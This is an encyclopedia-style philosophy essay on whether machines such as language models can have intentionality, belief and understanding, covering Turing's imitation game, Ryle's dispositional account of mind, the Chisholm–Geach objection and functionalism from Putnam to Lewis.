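# Machine Intentionality and Understanding, and the Dispute over Dispositional Accounts of Mind

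## The question and the terms it uses

The question of machine intentionality is whether a machine's states and outputs can be about things in the world and, if they can, whether the machine believes or understands anything. It is part of an older dispute about what a mind is. Some philosophers hold that to believe or understand something is to be disposed to act and react in certain ways, or to have inner states that play certain causal roles. Their critics object that such accounts leave out inner experience or treat the outward signs of thought as thought itself. The machines in this dispute were imaginary for most of the twentieth century, but they now include language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and can hold a conversation.

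Suppose a nurse asks an assistant program where a patient's medicine is, and the program's language model produces the sentence "The pills are in the second drawer on the left." Does the model believe that the pills are there? Does it mean the sentence it produced? Does it understand that sentence? The case adapts Schwitzgebel's example of a nursing robot in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*.

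A person can mean a sentence without believing it, as a liar does when sending the nurse to the wrong drawer. A child can learn to say "Daddy is a doctor" with almost no idea of what a doctor is, and it is hard to name the day on which the child starts to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) takes this example from Robert Stalnaker. Meaning something may also require more than believing it. *Intentionality* (Speaks, 2007) sets out a well-developed analysis in which a speaker's meaning depends on the beliefs that the speaker intends to produce in the audience by getting them to recognise that intention. On this analysis, the model means something only if it has intentions about the nurse's beliefs, so having information about a drawer would not be enough.

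Whether the model feels anything is a fourth question. Some philosophers think its answer decides the other three, but that claim needs to be argued for.

### Being about something

Intentionality is aboutness. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, point out that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The word comes from the Latin for pointing or aiming, and it covers more than intending to act, since hopes, fears and memories also have intentionality. Franz Brentano brought the term into modern philosophy in 1874, in a short passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* reads as containing three theses. The first is that mental states point to things other than themselves. The second is that these things have a peculiar status, which Brentano named "intentional inexistence". The third is that all mental states, and only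 mental states, have intentionality.

Aboutness is peculiar in two ways. First, a mental state can be about something that does not exist. A person can want a two-ton diamond although no such diamond exists, but nobody can sit on a chair that does not exist. Second, aboutness depends on how a person thinks of the object. If the pills are warfarin, a nurse who picks them up picks up warfarin, but the nurse can believe that the pills are in the drawer without believing that the warfarin is.

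The content of a mental state or sentence is what it expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" have the same content or, in philosophical terms, express the same proposition. Content differs from reference, which is the thing in the world that a word picks out. In Speaks's example, "Zeus" plausibly has a content but doesn't refer to anybody. A propositional attitude is a mental state that takes a stance on a proposition. If a nurse believes that the pills are in the second drawer, a patient hopes that they are, and a visiting parent with a toddler fears that they are, the three have different attitudes with the same content. Belief is the attitude of regarding something as true. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, believing something also typically disposes a person to act as if it were true.

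Maps and sentences are about things, which is a problem for Brentano's claim that only mental states have intentionality. Defenders of the claim usually distinguish original from derived intentionality. The ink marks in a written sentence about Napoleon are about him because people who know of him use them to communicate, so their intentionality is derived. The writer's belief about him seems to need no such user, which would make its intentionality original.

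Dennett and Haugeland test the distinction on a computerized encyclopedia that answers questions. Naive users might think they were communicating with somebody, but the natural verdict is that the machine remains a tool, and that its answers are about things only through the purposes of the people who built and use it. Dennett and Haugeland call this line of thought a persuasive theme and "not really an argument", which is a reason for caution in extending it to language models. They also describe a drinks machine that goes into a certain state when it receives a US quarter. Its owners ship it to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas, coins that the US mints struck from the same stock. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but a US quarter now counts as a slug and accepting one counts as a mistake, because what the state "meant" always depended on what the owners wanted from the machine.

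Jerry Fodor, John Searle and others who believe in original intentionality conclude that the machine's state never really meant anything. Dennett and Haugeland instead deny that human mental states have a special, original kind of aboutness. In the pills case, the printed sentence has a meaning in English whatever goes on in the machine, just as it would on a scrap of paper. But the disagreement leaves open whether any state inside the model is about the drawer in its own right.

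### Dispositions, passing thoughts and experience

A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nothing ever touches it. Fragility is a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way (the manifestation) in certain conditions (the trigger). The simplest analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) traces to Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. O. Quine, is a conditional: an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case.

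Counterexamples to the simple conditional are easy to find. If the glass is packed carefully, it would survive a blow, though most people would still call it fragile. The packing masks the disposition without removing it. A disposition can also be mimicked. David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish within earshot of someone who hates the sound styrofoam makes and will tear the dish apart if anything strikes it. The dish would break if struck, but it is not fragile. Some philosophers keep the simple conditional and redescribe the cases. On their account, the packed glass has lost the disposition to break when struck but kept the disposition to break when struck without packing.

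Beliefs bring the same complications. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, describes Joe, who believes that there is beer in his fridge. Other things being equal, Joe will say so when asked, and will go to the fridge when he wants a beer. But he may stay silent because he is stingy, does not understand the language of the question, or would set off a bomb by speaking. Such conditions excuse his silence, and he still has the belief. If Joe denies having beer and no lie, misunderstanding or outside pressure explains the denial, the natural conclusion is that he does not realise it is there. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule will separate the excused failures from the others. One has to judge how widely the rest of the pattern would break down, and how much a failure in those circumstances matters.

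In the pills case, suppose that developers have trained the model to withhold the location of medicines from visitors. Its silence then looks like Joe's stinginess. But such training would not explain why a model names a different drawer when the nurse rewords the question. And if a hidden clerk were typing the replies, the program would respond just as a believer would, but its responses would not count towards its having the belief, as in the case of the styrofoam dish. So correct answers alone do not establish the disposition. How the answers are produced and how far the pattern extends also matter.

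Philosophers also distinguish standing beliefs from occurrent ones. The encyclopedia entry on belief gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. He has this belief occurrently when the thought crosses his mind, which is rare, and as a standing belief the rest of the time, even when he is asleep. Nearly everyone accepts the distinction, including those who think a standing belief is a stored record that the mind retrieves. But a strict dispositionalist, who holds that believing is having a pattern of dispositions, has to describe Harry's passing thought as a manifestation of the belief rather than a belief itself.

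Experience, or phenomenal consciousness, is "what it is like" for a subject to be in a state, a phrase Thomas Nagel made famous in 1974. Qualia are the felt qualities of such states, like the pain of a toothache or the smell of coffee. Ned Block distinguishes experience from access consciousness, which a state has when its content is available for reasoning and for controlling speech and action. A machine might have access consciousness without experience. Philosophers disagree about whether belief involves experience. Some hold that there is something it is like to think that 5 is a prime number, while others find only a few words of inner speech. Searle and Galen Strawson derive intentionality itself from consciousness, so on their view a system incapable of experience could not have beliefs.

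### Turing's game and the argument from consciousness

The dispute over machines took its first modern form when Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He thought the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing predicted that within about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

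Turing did not offer the imitation game as a definition of thinking. He granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is so different from what a person does that the machine fails the game, and he was interested in success rather than failure.

One objection Turing answered was what he called the argument from consciousness, which he took from a 1949 lecture by Geoffrey Jefferson. Jefferson would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, in its extreme form, this view implies that one can be sure a machine thinks only by being the machine. The same reasoning applied to other people leads to solipsism, the view that one can be sure only of one's own mind. In practice, people adopt the "polite convention that everyone thinks".

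He then turned to the oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it parrot fashion. Turing imagined an examiner asking the sonnet-writing machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The machine replies that it wouldn't scan. It accepts that "a winter's day" would scan, but says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day rather than a special one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still describe such answers as "an easy contrivance". He did not deny that consciousness is mysterious, but he doubted that the mystery had to be solved before his own question could be answered.

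The charge of solipsism works against a critic who demands certainty. But Jefferson's words can also be read as stating what must be true of a thinking machine, that feelings lie behind the poem, whether or not anybody could verify it. Turing's reply does not address that claim. The polite convention also does not extend to computers without further argument, since people resemble one another in body and history as well as in conversation. The oral examination is the stronger part of his reply, because examiners do rely on such questioning to tell understanding from rote learning. But a critic can accept good answers as evidence that people understand and still deny that understanding consists in giving them.

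### What a language model is

Turing wanted his rules to allow machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked. Language models fit that description, although the procedure that produces them is well understood. Goldstein and Levinstein outline it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* A model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The network turns every token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and passes the embeddings through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates a token's embedding with information from earlier tokens, and a further small network refines the result. In the phrase "second drawer", for example, the embedding for "drawer" can come to reflect the word "second". The last token's final embedding is used to calculate the probabilities.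 The program then picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In training, developers feed the network the openings of existing texts and use gradient descent to adjust its parameters in small steps, so that it gives a higher probability to what actually came next. During fine-tuning, the second phase, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and further adjustments make well-rated responses more likely. The weights are the parameters set by training, and they stay fixed while the model answers. Activations are the temporary patterns of numbers produced as the network processes a particular text. That text is called the context, and it consists of the prompt and whatever the model has produced so far.

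These distinctions affect where to look for a belief. The weights may well carry the information that Paris is the capital of France, but they are unlikely to carry anything about one ward's drawers. If the model answers the nurse correctly, it is probably because the program has put the ward's records into the context, and without those records the model would no longer tend to answer correctly. Goldstein and Levinstein look for representations of the world in the activations. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) instead consider language agents, which are programs that surround a model with stored memories and plans. They think the best candidate for a belief in such an agent is a sentence in its memory file. That sentence lasts like a standing belief, though it is stored outside the network.

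### How each position would answer

The main positions would treat the nurse's case as follows.

- Ryle would ask what the system is disposed to say and do, for instance if the nurse reports that the drawer is empty. If belief takes bodily action, a robot could qualify and a model that only produces text could not.
- Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states, would look for a state that evidence about the drawer produces and that combines with goals to guide what the system does.
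- Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson would say yes if crediting the system with this belief, along with others and some desires, makes the best rational sense of its behaviour.
- On Schwitzgebel's liberal dispositionalism, belief includes dispositions to have experiences, such as feeling surprise at an empty drawer. A system with no experience would be at most a borderline believer, though it could still have belief*, his term for belief without the commitment to experience.
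- Representationalists want to know whether the system contains an inner representation with the content that the pills are in the second drawer, and whether it uses that representation in reasoning and planning as believers use theirs.
- Searle would say that running a program is never enough for understanding, however good the answers. His Chinese room, in which a man follows rules for arranging Chinese characters that mean nothing to him, is the best-known argument for that conclusion.

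## Ryle: mental states as dispositions

The best-known account of mental states as dispositions, in Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), grew out of an attack on a rival picture of the mind, which Ryle called the "official doctrine" and traced mainly to Descartes. This doctrine holds that every person has a body and a mind. The body takes up space and obeys mechanical laws, and anyone can observe it. The mind takes up no space, and only its owner can observe what goes on in it. A person therefore has two histories, one public and one private. On this view, to say that a colleague knows, hopes or intends something is to report an event in the colleague's private history, or a tendency for such events to occur. Ryle was openly rude about this picture and named it "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine".

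### The ghost and the category mistake

Ryle's complaint starts from the fact that people use mental words well. Teachers and biographers call someone careful or vain, are usually right, and correct themselves when they are wrong. If such words reported events that only one person could observe, nobody else could check whether they were used correctly. People who seem to be idiots might have rational inner lives, and nobody could tell a man from a robot. Arguing from one's own case helps very little, because on the official doctrine each person has looked inside only one mind. Someone who has looked inside many railway signal boxes can infer the levers behind a moving signal, but someone who has looked inside only one, and knows nothing about how railway companies standardise their equipment, is guessing.

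This is a strong argument against events that only their owner could observe. Hidden physical causes are harder to dismiss, since scientists often find them. Julia Tanney, who wrote the commentary in the 2009 edition of the book, thinks the argument works against them too. She argues that if remarks about what people believe were about unseen brain states, ordinary well-grounded remarks would become guesses. Her opponents can answer that people correctly recognised water, which was always H2O, long before they knew any chemistry.

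Ryle thought that Descartes had made a "category mistake", treating something as one kind of thing when it belongs to another. Ryle's example is a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The visitor expects one more building, but the university is the way those institutions are organised. Descartes saw that the vocabulary of mechanics does not capture thinking and purpose, and he concluded that words for thinking must describe a second, non-mechanical set of causes hidden behind the first.

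Ryle accepted that mental processes occur, such as doing long division or making a joke. He also did not want to reduce mind to matter, because he thought materialists made the same mistake as Descartes when they asked which of the two really exists. But his examples of the university and the gloves only illustrate the charge of a category mistake and do not prove it. A dualist will reply that the mind really is an extra thing, and Ryle accepted that he had to show what absurdities follow from treating it as one.

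### The regress

The absurdity Ryle pressed hardest is a regress in what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that people act intelligently by first thinking of the right rule and then carrying it out. On this view, a chef silently recites the recipe and then cooks. But thinking about what to do is itself something that people do well or badly. If every intelligent act needed earlier intelligent thinking to guide it, that thinking would need earlier thinking too, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin. Some intelligent acts must therefore be intelligent because of something other than earlier thinking.

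Ryle showed that the regress arises both in choosing a principle and in applying it. A man about to swim out to someone drowning has to think of a relevant principle rather than a cooking recipe, and picking out what is relevant already takes intelligence. Principles are also general, so people have to judge when they apply. A soldier can accept everything Clausewitz wrote about strategy and still be a poor general because he cannot make that judgment. Further principles about how to apply the first ones would not help, since he would have to apply those as well.

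The regress argument is consistent with people planning, but it rules out planning as the source of all intelligence. It also leaves room for inner processes that run automatically and need no intelligence of their own, because the regress depends on every inner step being intelligent. Jerry Fodor, among others, built a theory of mind on the assumption that underlying psychological mechanisms explain behaviour.

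Tanney replies with the example of a chef who learned by training and imitation, and his wife, who cooks from recipes that somebody wrote down after watching him. The wife can misread a recipe, or read it correctly and botch a step. If the chef follows the same recipe "tacitly", he cannot make either mistake, so it is hard to see in what sense he follows it. This is a good reason not to describe an automatic process as following a rule, but it does not rule out that such a process causes the chef to cook well.

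### What makes an act intelligent

A parrot may squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone states premises that entail it, and a drunk may make the one chess move that wrecks his opponent's plan. Neither performance is intelligent, but both may look and sound just like intelligent ones, so what do they lack?

Ryle says spectators put the drunk's chess move down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules, if he would be unlikely to repeat it in the same position, and if he cannot describe the threat it met. They judge the move by what else he can do, not by looking for a hidden act behind it. Ryle applies the same test to a soldier who hits the bull's eye. If the soldier has the skill, he can hit it or come close again when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and he can tell the man beside him how much to allow for the wind.

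Skills of this kind are cases of knowing how, which Ryle distinguished from knowing that something is true. A boy knows how to play chess if he can make the moves, even if he picked up the game by watching and cannot state a single rule. Being able to recite the rules is not enough.

Ryle argues that knowing how to do something requires applying standards as well as meeting them. A good clock keeps time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but nobody calls them intelligent because, he says, they don't apply the standards they meet. An intelligent performer watches for mistakes, corrects them and builds on what works. Training produces skills, in which each performance can change the next, while drill produces habits that only repeat earlier performances. For example, a skilled mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark is still learning how to walk on them.

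### Licences to infer

Ryle called the brittleness of glass a single-track disposition because it shows itself in more or less one way. Most mental dispositions, like hardness, show themselves in indefinitely many ways. A hard object resists pressure, makes a sharp sound if struck, and hurts anyone who bumps into it. Jane Austen had to describe what the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* did, said, thought and felt in a great many situations to show her particular kind of pride.

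Belief works the same way. A skater can insist that the ice will hold and still show his doubts by keeping to the edge of the pond, calling his children back and glancing at the life-belts. Ryle's account of believing that the ice is thin includes warning others, skating warily and drawing conclusions, but also shuddering and imagining disasters. Silently repeating the sentence "The ice is thin" is neither necessary nor sufficient for believing it.

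Ryle held that a statement about a disposition licenses inferences rather than reporting a hidden event. He called such a statement an "inference-ticket" and compared it to a season ticket. "John Doe knows French", for example, entitles anyone who has the ticket to infer, from the fact that John has read a telegram in French, that he made sense of it. The limits of the ticket are vague. John still counts as knowing French if he fails to answer when he is drunk or cannot translate a highly technical treatise.

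The same licence supports explanations. Suppose a man passes his neighbour the salt out of politeness when the neighbour asks for it. Ryle counted the request as the cause, and politeness as a tendency that explains the man's response to it, just as brittleness explains why the glass broke when the stone hit it. Place (1999) points out in *Ryle's Behaviorism* that this contrast assumes that causes must be events occurring immediately before their effects. Other philosophers call brittleness a cause.

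One may also ask why the inferences that a dispositional statement licenses hold. Glass shatters because of its molecular structure, and Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, notes that philosophers now commonly refer to such a "causal basis" when they discuss dispositions. Ryle replied that people know that a wire conducts electricity without having found any hidden process in it. That is true, but the fact that people can draw these inferences without knowing about the structure gives no reason to think that there is none.

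### Understanding as an ability

Ryle thought the official doctrine had absurd consequences for how we understand other people. When two people watch a game of chess and only one knows how to play, both see every move, but only that one can tell a clever move from a stupid one. According to the doctrine, the spectator who knows chess understands the game by inferring hidden events in the competitors' minds from their moves. Nobody could check such an inference, so nobody would ever have understood Euclid. Yet ordinary schoolchildren follow much of his reasoning.

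Ryle argues instead that understanding is part of knowing how. Someone who knows how to tie a clove hitch uses that knowledge in tying one, but also in teaching a pupil, spotting a clumsy movement, working out what went wrong in a bad knot, or predicting the result of a slip. Many of these can be done without string. Following a performance uses the same competence as performing, although the follower only has to find what the performer invents.

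Ryle added two qualifications. A young sailor may recognise a badly tied knot without being able to describe how to tie it properly. Following a performance also takes less skill than giving one, so a good drama critic may be a poor actor. But some competence is necessary, and a critic of embroidery must at least know how to sew. "Competence" has to be read broadly here, because a person who has never been able to speak may understand speech very well. Ryle has to find the relevant competence in how that person responds to speech.

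On Ryle's account, a pupil in Turing's oral examination who gives good answers, and could give many others like them, is exercising understanding, not just giving evidence of it.

### Was Ryle a behaviourist?

Textbooks often present Ryle as the father of logical behaviourism, the view that statements about minds can be translated into statements about actual and possible behaviour. Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel were clearer proponents of this programme. They were logical positivists who wanted to bring psychology into a single science based on physics, and they held that the meaning of a statement is the way one would check it. On this view, "This watch runs well" is short for statements about its mechanism, its hands and the movement of the planets. "Paul has a toothache" is likewise short for the physical statements that would verify it, none of which contains psychological words.

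On the usual reading, Ryle held a softer version of behaviourism. He translated mental statements into conditionals about what a person would do, and he described that behaviour as whole actions, such as paying a debt, instead of muscle movements. Speaks (2006) reads him this way in the lecture notes *Ryle’s behaviorist view of the mind*, and reports the common complaint that behaviourists like Ryle hint at full analyses but never give them. The blog post *Ryle and Behaviorism* (2012) describes a disagreement over this reading between Tanney and Jason Stanley, who defends it in his book *Know How*.

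Tanney argues that Ryle was not a behaviourist of any sort. Ryle said that spelling out a disposition such as gregariousness would take an infinite series of conditionals, so he can hardly have been promising to translate statements about the mind into statements about behaviour. His description of the pride of Austen's heroine includes her thoughts and feelings, which such a translation would have to remove. He also thought that reducing minds to bodies repeated the category mistake.

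Tanney's deepest reason concerns what Ryle thought philosophy was for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, which she also wrote, explains this purpose through his comparison with a villager who can walk anywhere in the village but has never had to draw a map of it. People likewise know how to use words like "believe" and "voluntary" but have never had to set out how these words relate to one another. The philosopher sets out those relations, which does not require replacing mental words with other words.

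Place nevertheless calls Ryle a behaviourist, though one whose behaviourism comes from the philosophy of language rather than laboratory psychology. If people learn words by being shown publicly observable examples, then mental words must mainly describe what people publicly say and do. This argument does not require translating mental words into physical ones, so Place and Tanney disagree more about the label than about Ryle's view. Ryle's text supports Tanney on translation. But he said that mental descriptions are about how people conduct parts of their "predominantly public behaviour", and he predicted that readers would call the book behaviourist. He also admitted that he had left a great deal unsaid about sensations.

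### Belief, desire and the umbrella

Whether Ryle was a translator matters because the most famous objection to behaviourism is an objection to translation. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both raised it in 1957. Suppose that a translator starts with this definition:

*Anna believes that it will rain if and only if she would take an umbrella when she goes out.*

But Anna may enjoy getting wet, in which case she believes that it will rain and leaves the umbrella at home. Or she may want to stay dry but think that umbrellas are useless in the local wind. The translator therefore adds two conditions:

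*Anna believes that it will rain if and only if she would take an umbrella when she goes out, provided that she wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas help.*

This is closer to the truth, but the definition now contains "wants" and "believes", the kind of words the translator promised to eliminate. Defining the desire first does not help, because wanting to stay dry leads Anna to take an umbrella only if she believes that it will rain. Each definition therefore needs the other. Adding more behaviour raises the same problem, since Anna will bring in the washing only if she wants it dry, and will answer a question about the weather truthfully only if she wants to be honest. We also cannot infer her belief from the act, because she may take the umbrella for shade on a day that she expects to be cloudless. Her behaviour fits combinations of beliefs and desires, so no single belief can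 be defined by its own distinctive behaviour.

Instead of specifying what Anna would do, a behaviourist could say only that she has a disposition, which unusual desires may mask, just as careful packing masks a glass's fragility by keeping it from breaking. Schlosser rejects this move because packing has nothing to do with what fragility is, whereas it is part of the nature of belief that it combines with desire to guide action.

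Chisholm, in *Perceiving*, found the same circle in attempts to define belief by what people say. A. J. Ayer had suggested that believing in unicorns involves being disposed to utter sentences containing words that refer to unicorns. But words refer to things only because people use them to express what they think, so "refer" needs explaining too. Carnap proposed to define reference by when a speaker would be willing to apply a word. On this definition, Karl, a German speaker, means by "Hund" whatever an object must be like for him to say yes when asked "Hund?" If Karl mistakes a fox for a dog and says yes, the fox meets the condition for being a "Hund". Counting only what Karl says most of the time does not solve the problem. If this is the only fox he ever meets, the definition implies that a fox is not what he means by "Fuchs". Defining the word by what Karl *believes* the object to be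 is the obvious repair, but it relies on belief, which the account was meant to define. Carnap later conceded that reference has to be defined in terms of belief.

The objection defeats any attempt to replace mental words with purely behavioural ones. It does much less damage to Ryle if Tanney is right that he never attempted this. Ryle wrote that a person who knows the ice is thin "and also cares" will tend to keep to the edge, so he recognised that behaviour depends on desires too. On his account, Anna's belief licenses an inference about the umbrella only together with other tickets, for what she wants and what else she thinks. People routinely use such tickets together without defining any of them.

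This defence leaves Ryle without a definition of belief that avoids both belief and desire, because his map explains each partly through the other. The complaint that Speaks reports is fair to that extent. Functionalists later answered the circularity by defining all the states together through their causal roles.

### A machine that performs intelligently

On Ryle's account, we can't dismiss a machine's performance just because no ghostly act of thinking lies behind it, since no such act lies behind a person's performance either. But a single good answer is weak evidence of understanding, because a parrot can make an apt remark and a drunk can make a good chess move by luck.

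In the case of the nurse and the pills, Ryle would ask whether the assistant notices when the records contradict each other, corrects itself when the drawer turns out to be empty, and can tell the nurse what caused its mistakes. A system that did all this would do more than the clock or the seal. It is less clear whether it would also learn as the mountaineer does. A correction can guide a language model for the rest of the conversation, but a model with fixed weights will lose it afterwards unless the surrounding program stores it. Ryle also reserved the word "intelligent" for persons responsible for their performances. He explained this responsibility largely through readiness to detect and correct mistakes, which leaves open whether a machine could qualify.

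On Ryle's account, a system that only produces text can have understanding more easily than belief, at least where the performance consists of words or symbols. It cannot shudder or skate warily, as someone who believes that the ice is thin tends to do. But a program that constructs sound arguments, finds the flaws in other people's and explains them to a beginner is exercising the competence that Ryle described. Surgery is different, because he held that a surgeon's skill lies in making the correct movements, not in stating medical truths. By the same standard, a program that has read every textbook on embroidery but never held a needle would be poorly qualified to judge sewing.

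The account also gives a reason not to look inside the machine for the answer. Tanney imagines a Martian who sees a ball go into a net twice, and people celebrate wildly only the second time. The Martian takes the ball, the net and the kicker back to a laboratory to find the difference. It finds nothing, because the difference is that the second kick scored a goal in a match. Tanney thinks philosophers and psychologists who search the brain for understanding are making the same mistake. Daniel Dennett disagrees, as she acknowledges. He thinks Ryle left open the important question of how brains enable people to do what they do.

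## Functionalism: mental states as causal roles

Functionalists agree with Ryle that the tie between pain and wincing is part of what pain is. But Ryle would not look inside a person or a machine for the causes of intelligent behaviour, while functionalists take pain to be an inner state that causes the wince. On their view, a state is pain because of its causal role, meaning its typical causes and effects, which include other mental states as well as injuries and winces.

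Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, explained the idea with a combination lock for a bicycle chain. Anyone can know what it is for the lock to be unlocked without having taken one apart. It is the state that setting the combination typically causes, and a lock in that state typically opens when somebody pulls it gently. Inside the lock is a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, which lets the lock open, so for these locks being unlocked is having the slots aligned. Lewis thought that people know what pain is in much the same way, by its typical causes and effects, and that some neural state will turn out to have that causal role.

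Functionalism improves on behaviourism in three ways. An inner state can really cause behaviour, whereas Lewis regarded a pure disposition as a fiction. The definition of one mental state can also mention others. And the definition only has to describe what typically happens, so it can handle two cases that had always been a problem for behaviourists. A perfect actor who fakes pain for life lacks the state that typically causes wincing, while a total paralytic can have that state without ever being able to show it.

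### Putnam's machines

Hilary Putnam reached a similar view through computing. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, taking his notion of a state from automata theory. Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* gives about the simplest useful example, a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

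| Coin | If the machine is in S1 | If the machine is in S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Gives nothing and goes to S2 | Gives a Coke and goes to S1 |
| Dime | Gives a Coke and stays in S1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel and goes to S1 |

What the machine does with a nickel depends on its state. S2 is in effect the state of having five cents in credit, but the table doesn't specify what S2 is made of. It could be the position of a lever or the charge on a capacitor. Any state counts as S2 if it is related to the coins, the Cokes and the other state in the way the table specifies. Nobody thinks the machine wants a dime when it is in S1, but the simplest version of machine functionalism makes a claim of that form about people, with a much larger table.

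The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) points out that a machine table avoids the objection to behaviourism that Anna's umbrella illustrated, because a state's effects can depend on the rest of the machine's condition.

Putnam's own proposal used probabilistic automata, in which the current state and input determine only how likely each next state and output is. On his hypothesis, an organism can feel pain if it has the right kind of organisation, and it is in pain when it receives inputs of a certain kind. The organisation has to include something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage, and those signals must rank very low in the organism's preferences. Putnam also wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single organism that can feel pain, so he added that the organism must not divide into parts that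 each have such an organisation. He admitted that his hypothesis was vague, but thought it less vague than the claim that pain is some physical state of the brain.

A state in a machine table is the condition of the whole machine at a given moment, which makes it an awkward model for a single belief. Two people with toothaches are in different states if one expects rain and the other expects sunshine, and nothing in the table corresponds to the toothache they share. Most later functionalists therefore define mental states by Lewis's method.

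### The octopus and the silicon alien

Putnam argued against the identity theory, which holds that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. The theory requires a single physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in when they feel pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Putnam thought this was possible, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and ended up with nearly the same structure. But the theory has to hold for every mental state. It fails if, for example, an octopus and a mammal can both be hungry but hunger has a different physical basis in each. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that at least one such case exists.

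Multiple realisability is the idea that different physical states can realise the same mental state by playing its causal role. A difference in materials is not enough to establish it. As Block notes, a piece of wood and a piece of metal can have the same temperature despite their different structures, because the average energy of their molecules is the same. The argument also requires that creatures in the same mental state need not share any such physical property. Block finds it hard to imagine what the shared property would be, and leaves it to opponents of the argument to suggest one.

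Speaks (2018), in *Multiple realizability and functionalism*, also sets out a version of the argument that relies on a merely possible case. Surely an alien made of silicone could feel pain, the argument goes, and if so, pain is not a brain state. This version is less useful in a dispute about machines, because somebody who doubts that a computer could feel anything will also doubt that the alien could, so the octopus is a better example. Putnam's other argument doesn't need aliens either. People would not call an animal thirsty unless it tended to look for a drink and stop drinking when it had had enough, so any two animals they call thirsty will at least seem to have roughly the same organisation.

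### Lewis's definition, step by step

Lewis (1972) treats words such as "pain" and "belief" like the names in the detective story that opens *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*. A detective announces to a roomful of people that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, and describes in detail what each of them did. Nobody in the room has heard these names before, but the story gives them a meaning, since X is whoever did what X does in the story. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of no other three people, then they are X, Y and Z.

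He starts by collecting platitudes, the things that everybody knows, and knows that everybody else knows, about how mental states, stimuli and behaviour affect one another. A serious list would be very long. Three sentences are enough to show how the method works on Anna and her umbrella:

1. Dark clouds in front of a person's open eyes tend to cause the belief that it will rain.
2. A recent soaking tends to cause the desire to stay dry.
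3. The belief that it will rain and the desire to stay dry together tend to cause a person to pick up an umbrella.

Next, join the three sentences with "and", and replace each mental term with a variable: *x* for the belief and *y* for the desire. The words for clouds, soakings and umbrellas stay, because we understood them before the theory came along. Write *Clouds(x)* for "dark clouds in front of a person's open eyes tend to cause *x*", *Soaking(y)* for "a recent soaking tends to cause *y*", and *Umbrella(x, y)* for "*x* and *y* together tend to cause a person to pick up an umbrella". Then add the claim that such states exist:

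∃x ∃y [Clouds(x) ∧ Soaking(y) ∧ Umbrella(x, y)]

Here "∃x" means "there is a state *x*" and "∧" means "and". This is the theory's Ramsey sentence, named after Frank Ramsey, and it contains no mental words. The last step is to define each mental state by its place in the whole:

Anna believes that it will rain ↔ ∃x ∃y [Clouds(x) ∧ Soaking(y) ∧ Umbrella(x, y) ∧ Anna is in x]

Anna wants to stay dry ↔ ∃x ∃y [Clouds(x) ∧ Soaking(y) ∧ Umbrella(x, y) ∧ Anna is in y]

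The sign "↔" means "if and only if". These definitions avoid the circle that Chisholm and Geach found in behaviourism. The belief is still defined partly by the desire, but the desire appears only as "some state *y* that a soaking tends to cause and that joins with *x* to cause umbrella-taking". Simultaneous equations work similarly. Finding *x* from *x* + *y* = 10 alone requires already knowing *y*, but adding *x* − *y* = 2 determines both numbers. An Anna who enjoys getting wet is no longer a counterexample, because she is in *x* without being in *y*, and so the theory gives no reason to expect her to take an umbrella.

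Three platitudes are far too few. The belief that it will hail would fit the role of *x* about as well as the belief that it will rain. Lewis required that exactly one set of states fit the story. If several do, he was inclined to say that the mental words name nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two. A thin theory can also fit something with no mind at all. Block's example is a theory on which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. One could easily build a gadget with artificial skin, a brow, a recorded "ouch" and two suitably connected states, and nobody would think it was in pain. Functionalists expect a rich enough theory to rule out such cases.

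Lewis required only that most of the platitudes be true. If no states fit them exactly, mental terms name the states that fit best, provided the fit is close enough. Each belief also doesn't need its own entry in the list, because belief can be a single state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature relates objects to numbers.

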